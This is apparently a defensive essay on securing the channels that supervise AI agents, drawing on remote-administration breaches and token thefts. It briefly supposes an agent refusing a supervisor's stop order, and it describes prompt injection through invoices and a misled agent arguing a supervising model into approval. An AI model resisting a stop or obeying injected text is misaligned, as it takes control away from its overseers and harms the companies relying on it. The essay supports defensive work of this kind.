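Outbound polling also removes the danger of a forgotten default password, because there is no gateway on the machine to protect. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports on a survey by the security company Wiz of LiteLLM, software that companies use to manage access to AI models. Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways, or 9.6%, still accepted the example administrator key. OpenClaw now will not start with a published example password.

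The remaining OpenClaw flaw, sending a token to the wrong server, could affect a polling system too. A polling computer sends its credentials to a server, so it must verify that the server is the right one. Remote Control uses TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, and is unavailable if the user has configured Claude Code to use a server other than Anthropic's.

With polling, the vendor's server checks who may give orders, matching each phone to an account and each account to its sessions. This server could have the same privilege flaw as OpenClaw. The vendor could then fix it once for every customer, whereas each OpenClaw owner has to install an update. But an intruder in the vendor's server might reach every connected session, while an intruder in one OpenClaw gateway reaches the agents attached to that gateway.

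Remote Control also makes the user's account more valuable to an attacker, because the account is designed to work from anywhere. If a gateway accepts only local connections, a stolen password is of little use to someone who can't reach the machine. The developer's email may matter just as much as the account if someone who controls the mailbox can reset the account.

Remote Control works only through Anthropic's servers, so a company can't route it through its own server to inspect or block commands. The company can either trust Anthropic to relay them or turn the feature off, for the whole organisation or on individual machines.

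A private network can make a gateway reachable without exposing it to the wider internet. OpenClaw recommends Tailscale Serve, which leaves the gateway listening only on its own machine and controls which other devices can reach it. This makes Tailscale part of the oversight channel. It also depends on the gateway's machine being trustworthy. OpenClaw warns that logging in through Tailscale without a token doesn't protect against hostile programs on the same machine, and a misled agent may be running one.

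Outbound polling is probably the better choice for a small manufacturer without security staff, which is more likely to misconfigure a gateway than to be harmed by a break-in at a large vendor. The choice is less clear for a hospital or a defence contractor, which may have staff who can run a gateway well and stronger reasons to keep transcripts off another company's servers.

### How long an order waits

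Polling adds a delay because an order waits at the server until the agent's computer next checks for orders. If the computer polls every 30 seconds, an order can wait up to 30 seconds, and the average wait is 15 seconds if orders arrive at random moments. Network and processing time add to this delay.

A 15-second delay is trivial for a new task but may matter for an order to stop. In the worst case, an agent that takes an action every two seconds could complete 15 more actions before it receives the order.

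Polling more often shortens the wait but increases the load on the server. If 10,000 agents each poll every 30 seconds, the server receives about 333 requests a second, and nearly all of them return nothing.

| Polling interval | Average wait | Longest wait | Requests per second from 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 2,000 |
| 30 seconds | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 333 |
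| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 33 |

If N agents each poll every T seconds, the average wait is T/2 seconds and the agents make an average of N/T requests a second, so halving the wait doubles the load. But if a power cut makes all 10,000 agents restart together, they may all poll in the same second unless the designer spreads out their start times.

A streaming connection avoids most of this trade-off. The agent's computer still opens the connection, so it needs no inbound port, but it then keeps the connection open so the server can send an order at once. The server has to maintain 10,000 open connections instead. It also needs a way to detect connections that have silently failed, since a dead connection can look idle.

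Even within one product, changes to settings may reach an agent more slowly than commands do. An open Claude Code session fetches its organisation's policy about once an hour. If a session learns of changes only that way, an administrator's decision to turn off Remote Control would take about half an hour on average to take effect, and about an hour at most. Anyone who plans to rely on a policy change in an emergency should test how long it takes.

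### Why management traffic looks like malware

Outbound polling produces beaconing, a pattern of repeated check-ins to a server. Malware often produces the same pattern for much the same reason. Company firewalls usually block unexpected incoming connections but let computers start connections to the web, so an intruder can control a machine inside more easily by having it connect to an outside server.

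In both cases, a program contacts a distant server, receives an encrypted instruction, carries it out and returns the result. Someone watching the network can see when and where the machine connected and how much data it sent. The traffic doesn't show whether the company authorised the program, which is what separates the legitimate program from the malicious one.

The number of connections makes inspection harder. If 10,000 agents poll every 30 seconds, they make 28.8 million check-ins a day, too many for any analyst to examine one by one.

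The 2020 SolarWinds compromise is the best-known case of malicious traffic that resembled management traffic. SolarWinds made Orion, software for monitoring and managing company networks. Attackers, whom the US government has identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted a malicious component into Orion before its release. According to CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, the component carried SolarWinds' genuine signature, and its communications were designed to mimic legitimate SolarWinds traffic. The security company FireEye found that they were disguised as traffic from the Orion Improvement Program, a SolarWinds service.

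SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The attackers then exploited a smaller group of high-value targets. CISA dates the intrusions to March 2020 or earlier, and FireEye detected one in its own systems that November.

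Administrators commonly gave Orion very broad privileges, which made it valuable to the attackers and caused containment to fail. An agent's control plane commonly has very broad privileges too. Closing inbound ports would not have prevented the compromise, because the malicious component arrived in an official update and opened its own outbound connections.

CISA told organisations not to conclude from the initial beacon alone that the attackers had used the backdoor, and to look for further unexplained communication. It recommended that organisations rebuilding Orion block all traffic between the Orion servers and the public internet. An agent that depends on a cloud model can't work under such a rule, so its owner has to decide which outside servers it may contact.

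In a more recent case, intruders used an AI provider's service to exchange messages with their malware. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes malware that the company's investigators discovered in July 2025, in a network where intruders had been present for several months. The malware fetched commands from OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, and returned results the same way, without using OpenAI's models.

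Microsoft stresses that the intruders misused normal features and did not exploit a vulnerability in OpenAI's service. OpenAI disabled an account and an API key that it believed they had used. Victims have a harder time fixing the problem on their side, because many companies now have good reasons to let their computers contact OpenAI. In most offices, a connection to a well-known AI provider used to be unusual enough to attract attention, but it is now little evidence of an intrusion.

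### Which protections survive a compromised relay

Both approaches can use a relay, whether it is a vendor's server or a company's own. Suppose an intruder takes it over. Five common protections then differ a great deal in what they still achieve:

| Protection | With the relay compromised |
|---|---|
| Signed commands | Still prevent forged or altered orders, if the signing key is elsewhere |
| Mutual authentication | Still works between the phone and the agent's computer, but not if each only authenticates the relay |
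| End-to-end encryption | Still hides the contents, if the relay can't substitute its own keys |
| Destination allowlist | Doesn't help, because the relay is on the list |
| Inventory of permitted agents | Doesn't stop bad orders, but shows which machines to disconnect |

*Signed commands* work like the signed approvals in the payment example, except that the agent's computer, not the bank, checks the signature. The signed text must name the intended computer and include an expiry time and a one-time value. Otherwise someone could resend last week's genuine order to resume payments just after the manager has paused them.

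Signing fails if the relay holds the key, as it might when the vendor's server signs orders on the customer's behalf. A signature also shows only which key signed the content, so the content is only as trustworthy as the process that preceded signing. In the SolarWinds attack, the malicious component had a valid signature because the attackers inserted it before the company signed the software.

*Mutual authentication* means that each end of a connection proves its identity to the other. OpenClaw supports this in both directions, since a remote client can store the fingerprint of the gateway's certificate and refuse any other, and devices identify themselves with signed keys. Checking the gateway's identity before sending a credential addresses the kind of mistake that misdirected the token.

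When a relay connects the phone and the agent's computer, however, the two devices often authenticate only the relay. A relay that has been broken into still has its genuine certificate, so both checks succeed. To be protected against the relay itself, the phone and the computer have to recognise each other's keys, which they could exchange when the manager is in the office with both devices.

*End-to-end encryption* encrypts each message on one device so that only the other can decrypt it. Whoever controls the relay can't read the manager's orders, but can still tell when they are sent and roughly how long they are. Anthropic says that Remote Control traffic passes through its API over TLS and that transcripts are stored on its servers, so the developer still relies on Anthropic to protect messages after they arrive.

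With end-to-end encryption, a new phone can't show earlier messages until another device shares the keys, and a user who loses every device may lose the history. The vendor also can't search messages for abuse. In the SesameOp case, the intruders encrypted their commands, so OpenAI would have learned little from reading the stored messages. OpenAI could still close the account, which suggests that a provider can respond to some abuse without reading the contents.

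For a coding agent, signing is probably worth adding before end-to-end encryption. A leaked transcript can be very damaging, but a forged command can leak the same files and also delete them. A law firm might reasonably add encryption first.

A *destination allowlist* limits the servers that a machine may contact. A strict list on the Orion machines could have blocked the first check-in to the attackers' domain. But an allowlist doesn't block a bad order from a permitted relay, and it wouldn't have stopped SesameOp in a company that allowed every program to contact OpenAI. A better rule specifies the program as well as the destination, so that the coding agent may contact its provider but an unrelated office tool may not.

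Writing that rule requires an *inventory of permitted agents*, a list of which agents run on which machines, who is responsible for them and which servers they use. Microsoft published a search that lists which programs on a company's computers connect to OpenAI's API and how many devices run each. An analyst can compare the results with the inventory and investigate any program that isn't on it. The analyst then has a manageable few dozen programs to review, rather than 28.8 million similar-looking check-ins.

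The inventory doesn't flag compromised software that belongs on it, as Orion did. Once the compromise is discovered, though, the inventory helps administrators find every affected machine quickly. If the relay itself is compromised, they also need a way to reach those machines without it, because none of the five protections can deliver an order that the relay blocks.

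## What compromises of remote administration tools show

Agent control planes are new, so there are few large break-ins to learn from. Remote administration tools have been widely used for decades, and attackers have compromised them many times.

Many small companies hand their IT to a managed service provider, or MSP. Suppose the manufacturer pays an MSP to look after its 40 computers, and the MSP has 50 customers of that size. A technician at one console can install software, copy files or run a command on any of 2,000 machines. Each machine runs a client program that carries out whatever the console sends, usually without approval from anyone at the machine. The MSP keeps this authority even when nothing needs fixing. An agent control plane has the same structure, with agents in place of the client programs.

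Malicious commands sent through such a tool also look legitimate. Kaspersky's *The SOC Files* explains that these tools rarely raise suspicion because they carry valid signatures and are often on a company's list of permitted software. Attackers therefore often use genuine tools for remote access. MITRE's *Remote Access Tools*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists several criminal groups that did so. One of them, Cobalt Group, used TeamViewer partly to keep access if it lost its own malware.

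The five cases below each involve a different point of failure. They are well-documented incidents, not a random sample, so they can't show which kind of failure is most common.

### A flaw in the management server

Kaseya makes VSA, a remote administration tool popular with managed service providers. On 2 July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in VSA servers that customers ran themselves. The servers accepted the criminals' unauthorized commands, and the client programs then installed ransomware.

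The server failed to ensure that answers were authorised, and the compromise was not contained because the client programs trusted the server completely. Many customers had also set their antivirus software to ignore the folders VSA used, as Kaseya's set-up instructions advised.

Kaseya said the criminals had compromised the servers of fewer than 60 customers, and that fewer than 1,500 businesses depended on those customers. Those upper limits work out to about 25 businesses per customer. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed hundreds of shops because the company that managed its tills used VSA.

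Kaseya learned of the attack from customers' reports. It shut down its cloud service as a precaution, told customers to switch off their servers, and released a fix on 11 July. MSPs therefore spent nine days without their main tool when their clients most needed help. Researchers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure had reported flaws in VSA that April, and Kaseya was still fixing them when the attack began.

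### A stolen vendor key

BeyondTrust sells Remote Support, software that help-desk staff use to view and operate other people's computers. In December 2024 the company found that an intruder had obtained an API key for the cloud version of the product. An API key is a secret that one program uses to identify itself to another, and this one allowed the intruder to reset passwords inside customers' copies of the service.

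One of those customers, the US Treasury, told the Senate that the intruder had used the key to override the service's security, reach some employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. The Treasury attributed the intrusion to a Chinese state-sponsored group. BeyondTrust counted 17 affected customers.

The service accepted the key because it was genuine, so the attackers did not need to steal a password from the Treasury. The guarantee that an answer came from an authorised source failed at the vendor, where the Treasury had no control.

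BeyondTrust noticed suspicious behaviour on 2 December, confirmed it on 5 December and told the Treasury on 8 December. It revoked the key, suspended the affected copies of the service, and fixed two flaws it found during the investigation. It later said that the intruder had entered one of BeyondTrust's cloud accounts through a flaw in another company's software, obtained the key there, and used it against a separate account that ran Remote Support. Keeping the accounts separate gave little protection because someone with access to one could obtain a key to the other.

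### A genuine tool used by the wrong people

In 2022, criminals sent employees of US federal agencies emails that appeared to come from a help desk, and persuaded some of them to run a genuine remote administration tool, ScreenConnect or AnyDesk, that connected to the criminals' servers. This gave the criminals access to agency computers without exploiting a flaw in either tool. CISA, the National Security Agency and MS-ISAC, a body that shares threat information among state and local governments, described the campaign in a January 2023 advisory, *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software*.

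The remote administration software worked as its makers intended, but attackers controlled it. They asked victims to log in to their bank accounts, changed the balance on the screen so that it appeared they had refunded too much, and asked for the excess back. The victims could not rely on their screens to show the true balance, much as the finance manager could not rely on a screen that an agent controlled.

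CISA found the campaign by searching old network records after an outside tip. It identified suspicious activity at two agencies, then related activity at many others. The earliest email it described dated from June, about four months before the search. The vendors had no flaw to fix, so the agencies had to find the unauthorised copies of the software and restrict which remote tools could run.

Attackers have since made such copies harder to remove. *Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access* (Raghavan, Kannan and Chakri, 2026) describes campaigns in which phishing emails led to the installation of one management tool, MSP360, which the attackers then used to install another, ScreenConnect. If a company removed only MSP360, the attackers would still have access through ScreenConnect.

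A valid signature doesn't prove that a program is safe either. According to Microsoft's *Signed malware impersonating workplace apps deploys RMM backdoors* (2026), attackers in February distributed fake workplace apps that installed remote management tools. The files carried an Extended Validation certificate, which a company can get only after additional identity checks. This is another reason to restrict where a program may connect (here, to which console) as well as which programs may run.

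### An extension left in place

The most recent large attack through ConnectWise's ScreenConnect began on 11 November 2026. The security company Huntress found that an intruder used several customers' cloud-hosted consoles to install rogue copies of ScreenConnect on at least 288 computers in 48 organisations (Otto, 2026, *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say*). The intruder reached about a third of the computers in the first ten minutes and all of them within about 90 minutes.

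Huntress traced the activity to RMM+, an extension by an independent developer that lets other software manage ScreenConnect sessions. RMM+ relied on a shared key and bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts, roles and multi-factor authentication (MFA). In two versions, the key check also failed to protect customers who had never set a key. Most of the installations Huntress reviewed appeared legitimate. Someone had usually added the extension for a project and never removed it.

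The intruder then deployed a toolkit called SCKit, which replaced the genuine ScreenConnect client with one the intruder controlled. The machine still looked normal to its user. The toolkit also included code for reusing a technician's login session to reach other customers, but Otto reports that attempts to do this failed in every log Huntress had recovered and checked.

ConnectWise's *Latest Advisories* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of a break-in to its own infrastructure, and that its initial assessment also pointed to the extensions. ConnectWise disabled five of them in about 400 customer environments. That figure counts environments where at least one of the extensions was installed, not confirmed compromises, so it doesn't contradict Huntress's count of 48 organisations. ConnectWise also said it couldn't see what had happened inside customers' systems after the intruder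 got in, so each customer had to investigate for itself.

A year earlier, ConnectWise had added integrity checks when someone installs an extension, according to its *ScreenConnect 25.8 Security Patch* (2025). These checks can stop a tampered or untrusted extension, but they do little about a weak login in an extension that an administrator chose to install.

ConnectWise could disable extensions only in the cloud. Customers who ran their own ScreenConnect servers had to do it themselves, and on 16 November the company reported that researchers were still seeing attacks on servers where the extensions remained active.

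### A hijacked update path

cPGuard is a security product for web-hosting servers, made by a company called OPSShield. The servers regularly fetch updates and install them with full administrator rights. On 2 November 2026 an attacker used a stolen key to place fake updates in OPSShield's storage. Over the next 70 minutes or so, about 2,950 servers installed one, according to Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*.

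The fake update collected password hashes, access keys and other secrets, and installed a backdoor. It sent the stolen data to OPSShield's own licensing server, where the attacker could collect it, so an allowlist that let cPGuard contact only its maker's servers would not have blocked the transfer.

The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports that OPSShield detected the attack within 12 hours. The company initially estimated that the attacker had retrieved 32 files, each from one customer's server. This estimate is much smaller than the number of servers that installed the update, but it includes only files OPSShield knew the attacker had taken.

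OPSShield revoked the stolen key, replaced its other credentials and released an update that removes the hidden access. According to The Hacker News, the update can't make stolen passwords and keys safe again, so customers have to replace those too. OPSShield also began removing its own support-access keys from customers' servers. This would be sensible even without the attack, because a thief could use a support key even when nobody needs support.

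OPSShield doesn't yet know how the attacker got the update key. If servers accept only updates signed with a second key that the vendor keeps away from the storage system, an attacker who steals only the storage key can't make them install a fake update. This protection would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, in which the attackers inserted malicious code before the update was signed.

### Comparing the five cases

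| Case | What people trusted | What failed | Known reach | How it came to light | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya VSA, 2021 | The management server | Its check on who could give orders | Fewer than 60 customers and 1,500 businesses below them | Customers' reports | Shutdown, then a fix nine days later |
| BeyondTrust, 2024 | The vendor's key | The vendor's protection of that key | 17 customers, including the US Treasury | The vendor noticed suspicious behaviour | Revoked key, suspended services, two fixes |
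| US agencies, 2022 | A genuine tool and a plausible email | Control over who held the console | Two agencies at first, then many others | A tip and a search of old records | Removal of unauthorised tools, limits on which could run |
| ScreenConnect and RMM+, 2026 | An extension with its own login | The extension's key check | At least 288 computers in 48 organisations | Huntress's investigation | Disabled extensions, updated clients |
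| cPGuard, 2026 | The update store | Protection of the key to the store | About 2,950 servers | OPSShield's detection, within 12 hours | Revoked key, clean update, new credentials |

Stronger administrator logins would probably have prevented few of these attacks. The Kaseya and RMM+ attackers bypassed the normal login, the BeyondTrust intruder had a vendor's key, and the federal employees ran the software themselves. MFA might have helped at OPSShield, depending on how the attacker got the key. MFA is still worth having because stolen passwords are a common problem, but it protects only the access routes that require it.

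Requiring signed commands, and keeping the signing key off the server, would have helped more. If each computer accepted only commands signed by its own MSP's administrator, control of a VSA server or an RMM+ key would not have been enough to install anything. Signing would not have protected the federal employees, because the criminals ran the console and could have signed their own commands. It also makes routine work less convenient. An MSP that installs security updates at 3 a.m. needs either a technician awake to sign them or a key that software can use unattended, which an intruder might steal.

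The cases also complicate the choice between running a server and relying on a vendor. Kaseya's attackers hit only customers who ran their own servers, while the BeyondTrust intruder reached only customers of the cloud service. The intruder behind SCKit started with cloud-hosted consoles, but ConnectWise could disable the extensions there within hours. Customers with their own servers remained exposed for longer. The faster response in the cloud fits the earlier judgement that a small company without security staff is usually better off with a vendor, even if the vendor is no less likely to be breached.

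Speed was a problem in either arrangement. If the cPGuard servers installed the fake update at a steady rate over 70 minutes, an administrator who stopped the update after 30 minutes would have been too late to protect about 1,260 of them. Claude Code's hourly policy updates would also be too slow for an attack this fast.

Vendors can limit the damage by releasing changes in stages. If OPSShield had first sent each update to 1% of those 2,950 servers and waited 12 hours before sending it to the rest, only about 30 would have installed the fake update before the company detected it. This estimate optimistically assumes that the company would have detected it as quickly with far fewer victims. Staging also delays security updates, which leaves customers exposed for longer to the threats those updates are meant to stop. Changes to an agent's instructions are rarely as urgent, so staged release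 probably suits agent control planes better than it suits cPGuard.

### The supervisor's own device

People usually worry that someone will take over the console and attack the machines it manages. According to ConnectWise, SCKit was also designed to spread in the opposite direction, from an infected computer to the workstation of any technician who connected to it, and from there to other machines the technician could reach. Microsoft's report on the toolkit, *SCKit abuses ScreenConnect to deploy remote access and target technician sessions* (Patil and Jasmin, 2026), also describes technicians as targets.

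This is possible because a remote session carries data both ways. The technician runs a client program too, and a flaw in it, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, allowed unauthorised file transfers during an active session. ConnectWise released a fix, version 26.6.5, on 8 September 2026. Three days later CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ConnectWise security advisory (AV26-903)* (2026).

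Huntress had already seen signs of activity that spread by itself. *Rogue ScreenConnect Installations Across Unrelated Hosts Suggest Worm-Like Activity* describes rogue ScreenConnect clients that ran the same set of scripts at several unrelated customers.

On 12 November, ConnectWise reported that researchers had not seen SCKit's method of reaching technicians succeed. *Critical flaw in ScreenConnect exploited to run malicious files* (Jones, 2026) reports that Huntress found a compromised technician workstation the same day and a second one the next day. Huntress later found that attackers had compromised four more technicians during the month. These attacks used the September flaw, though not necessarily SCKit.

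Huntress also counted almost 690,000 file-transfer requests in less than a month. Most of them presumably achieved nothing, but an automated program can repeat a request indefinitely, so waiting for a technician with an old client takes little effort.

The fix had been available for 65 days when Huntress found the first workstation. One likely reason for the delay is that ConnectWise updated its cloud servers automatically but not the program on each technician's computer. An administrator who checked the version shown in the console could reasonably but wrongly conclude that everyone was protected. ConnectWise's *ScreenConnect™ 26.6.5 Security Patch* (2026) described how to remove the file-transfer permission from each role as a temporary measure.

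Even a careful technician can connect to an infected machine. Suppose one in 1,000 managed computers is infected, and a technician connects to 20 computers a day, chosen at random, for 20 working days. The chance of connecting to at least one infected machine is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%. For a team of ten, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 98%. The real chance is probably higher, because infected computers are more likely to malfunction, and people call the help desk when that happens.

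An agent's supervisor is in much the same position. When an agent does something odd, the supervisor naturally opens its session to look, which connects the supervisor's device to the machine most likely to be compromised. If that device also holds the logins for 50 other agents, one inspection could expose all of them.

ConnectWise told customers to use separate security software, not ScreenConnect, to investigate computers that might be infected. It also told them to revoke login sessions, because changing a password doesn't necessarily end a session that is already open, and to do this from a device they had good reason to trust. Both pieces of advice apply to agents. A company should decide in advance which device it will use to inspect a suspect agent, and that device shouldn't be the phone used to approve the agent's payments.

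A finance manager who approves invoices needs to see only a few lines of text. A supervisor's app that accepts only short text has far fewer ways to fail than a remote-control client that can also receive files, which is another argument for a hardware wallet or a phone app like Countersign. A developer who supervises a coding agent needs to see files, but could open them in an isolated viewer that holds no credentials.

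### What governments advise

The 2023 advisory on the federal break-ins recommends that organisations start by listing the remote access tools on their networks. It also recommends that they allow only approved tools to run, check their logs for copies run without installation, and require people to use approved tools from inside the network or through an approved connection, such as a virtual private network. An inventory of agents should likewise include every bridge, plug-in and connector that can send them instructions. RMM+ would have belonged on such a list, and the employee who added it for a project may already have left.

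In June 2023 CISA also ordered federal civilian agencies to act within 14 days of discovering a management interface reachable from the internet, either by taking it off the internet or by putting a separate access check in front of it. The check needs to be separate because flaws in the interface can let attackers past its own login page, as happened with Kaseya's server. OpenClaw's exposed gateways would be good candidates for the same rule. The order would not have helped the Treasury, which used a cloud service whose vendor had a key stolen.

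After the Kaseya attack, CISA and the FBI advised MSPs to limit remote management traffic to known pairs of network addresses, and advised MSP customers to keep backups disconnected from the company network. Address limits would have obstructed the rogue ScreenConnect clients, which connected to the intruder's server. Disconnected backups help a company recover lost data however the intruder got in, but they don't help with stolen data. A company whose agents edit files should keep at least one copy of those files that neither the agents nor their control plane can delete.

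CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other partners published their broadest advice in *Guide to Securing Remote Access Software* (2023). The guide suggests asking for MFA again if an account tries to send commands to ten or more devices within an hour, which is particularly useful for agents. The intruder in November reached roughly 96 computers in ten minutes and would have hit that limit in about a minute.

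The limit works only if every command passes through it. RMM+ bypassed user accounts and MFA, so a check attached to the login page would never have run. The limit would work better in the part of the server that sends commands, where it can count those from people, extensions and other software. An agent control plane could require approval on the manager's phone before any command goes to more than ten agents. An MSP that updates 2,000 machines every night would need only one approval for the whole batch. More sensitive changes may justify two approvers.

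There is less advice on stolen vendor keys, since customers can't protect a key they don't hold, but they can limit when it works. If the Treasury's help desk had needed remote access for only two hours a week and kept it off otherwise, the key would have been useful for about 1% of the week. An intruder could wait for those two hours, but would have less time to work and be more likely to be noticed. An agent that has to respond to customers at night can't be switched off like this, but the vendor's ability to change its settings can be.

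### Where agents differ

A remote administration client runs the exact commands its console sends, whereas an agent interprets an instruction and decides how to carry it out. This makes a compromised control plane easier to use, because the intruder can state a goal in ordinary language and leave the agents to work out the details on each machine.

Detection becomes harder for the same reason. Huntress could link unrelated customers because the rogue clients kept running the same scripts. If an intruder gave 300 agents the same harmful goal, they might pursue it through 300 different sequences of ordinary-looking actions. Investigators would need a record of the instruction each agent received and who sent it, as well as the commands that ran.

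An agent's ability to interpret orders may be an advantage, because the agent might refuse to encrypt a company's files, whereas VSA's client programs could not recognise that this was a bad idea. Relying on such a refusal would be unwise, because a well-worded order may seem reasonable to the agent. The agent might also refuse its supervisor's order to stop if it concludes that the order is a mistake. Stop orders should therefore go to the harness, which can halt the agent whether or not the agent agrees.

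The biggest difference between agents and remote administration tools is that agents read untrusted text. Attackers in the five cases needed a flaw, a key or an employee's help before they could send commands. A ScreenConnect client doesn't follow instructions in a document saved on the same computer, but an agent that processes invoices might follow a prompt injection in one, and anyone who can send the company an invoice can try this. Securing the control plane is therefore necessary for agents, but it protects against a smaller share of the risk than it does for remote administration tools.

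The route from a compromised machine back to its supervisor is also easier in an agent deployment. SCKit needed a flaw in the technician's client, but an agent routinely sends its supervisor text, and a misled agent can use that text to argue for an approval. If the supervisor is another language model, it might follow instructions contained in the text. Kodathala and colleagues' model approvers did well when they read a card generated from the real action. This suggests giving a supervising model structured facts where possible and keeping the agent's own messages out of the supervising model's decision.

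Companies have more freedom to limit an agent than they had with these tools. A program that repairs any fault on any computer needs very broad rights, and cPGuard needed them to inspect a whole server. An invoice agent needs only to read bills and prepare payments. If it runs in a restricted environment and the bank enforces the €10,000 daily cap, an intruder who takes over its control plane still can't empty the account. A coding agent with full rights on a developer's laptop lacks such limits and is closer to a VSA client.

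Cleaning up after an attack takes more work with agents than with remote administration tools. ConnectWise advises customers to clear any unauthorised commands still waiting on the server, because a computer that reconnects later could carry them out. An agent may also keep notes from earlier sessions, and an instruction planted there could remain after an administrator changes the password, installs a clean update and replaces the keys. Before reconnecting the agent, the administrator therefore has to inspect those notes or restore a copy made before the attack.

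## Connectors and the credentials they hold

Suppose the finance manager wants the invoice agent to collect supplier bills from email. The manager clicks "Connect", logs in to the mail service and agrees to a list of permissions. The mail service issues a token, which the connector presents every time it fetches mail. The manager consents once, and the connector may still be reading the mailbox months later.

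An approval releases one payment, whereas a token lets whoever holds it do everything on its list of permissions, as often as they like, without the mail service requiring further approval.

### Scope, expiry, refresh and revocation

*Scope* is what the token allows, such as reading mail but not sending it. People can normally grant only the access they have themselves, but administrators have broad access, so a connector set up by one can end up with far more than it needs.

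Expiry limits how long a token works. If an access token lasts an hour and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 30 minutes on average.

Many connectors hold a refresh token as well as an access token, and they exchange it for new access tokens without involving the manager. A thief who takes the refresh token can often keep renewing access after the original access token expires, until someone notices.

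*Revocation* cancels the tokens, usually at the service that issued them. Uninstalling the connector or ending the vendor's contract doesn't necessarily revoke anything.

### What MCP requires

Many connectors are MCP servers. The July 2026 revision of the MCP standard, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), bases consent on OAuth:

1. The agent's software contacts the MCP server, which refuses the request and says where to get authorisation and, ideally, which scopes to ask for.
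2. The software opens a browser page where the user consents.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token for that MCP server, and sometimes a refresh token.
4. The software sends the access token with every request, and the MCP server must check that the token was meant for it.

Because of the last check, a token for the invoice server doesn't work on the calendar server. An MCP server also must not forward the user's token to another service. To reach the mail service, for example, it must use a separate token. An intruder in the MCP server could still steal that token, so the rule limits the damage without removing the risk.

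The agent's software should start with few scopes and ask for more when an action needs them. Each request includes the old scopes as well as the new ones so that earlier tasks keep working, which means permissions accumulate. An agent that needed to delete files once in April may still be able to delete files in December unless someone revokes its token.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens. It also requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for "public clients", meaning software that can't securely store a secret of its own, such as an app on a laptop. A vendor's hosted service usually can, so this requirement wouldn't normally apply to it.

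Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its authorisation rules apply only to servers reached over web connections. A server on the user's own machine typically takes its credentials from the machine's settings, with no consent page. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that such servers may have direct access to the user's system, and requires one-click installers to show the full command before running it. Buyers of a product that "supports MCP" therefore still need to ask how it stores and limits credentials.

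### Three ways a connector can weaken oversight

- Someone steals the stored token and contacts the service directly. The harness never sees the action, so the approver gets no request.
- The connector brings in text that poses as the supervisor's instruction, and the agent follows it.
- The connector gives the agent access to the inbox or chat account where approvals arrive.

A stolen token does harm even if the agent behaves perfectly. The other two problems work through the agent, so revoking tokens after a theft doesn't prevent them.

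### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to customers' other services, most notably Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that customers were in effect trusting Salesloft's cloud, though most of them probably thought of Drift as just another approved app.

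Salesloft, in findings quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, traced the theft to its GitHub account, which an intruder had accessed between March and June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the account by Google's threat-intelligence staff. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, including support cases and records of accounts and users. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems.

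On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. It also told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

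Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* uses the word "targeted". That is safer than saying the intruder compromised all 700, as some later accounts do, because at least one target, the login company Okta, lost no data. Nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed their involvement when CyberScoop published its article.

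The services accepted genuine tokens from the wrong holder, so having one did not guarantee that the source was authorised. How well each customer could contain the incident then depended on what it had done beforehand.

The internet-services company Cloudflare (2025) found that the intruder first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The company learned of the problem on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. No supervisor could have reacted in time to stop the copying. A limit on how many records one connector may export might have helped, since a website chatbot has little reason to download every support case.

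Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. Its Drift token was still active because the company planned to retire it by the end of August, after making sure nothing else depended on it. The intruder used the token to take customers' contact details and the text of some support cases.

Okta had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from a known range of network addresses. When the intruder tried the token from outside that range, Salesforce rejected it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this restriction the most important control that prevented a breach. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), the company's controls also protected it that autumn, when intruders stole tokens from another vendor, Gainsight.

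### Credentials inside ordinary data

Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had included when asking for help. It replaced all of them and found no sign of misuse. But permission to read can be more powerful than it looks, because a connector that can read support cases can also read any key that someone has pasted into one.

In autumn 2026 the same weakness had worse consequences at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, reports that the company had issued an access key to Fireworks, a vendor that trained and ran models. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used its read-only access to storage to copy records of coding-agent sessions.

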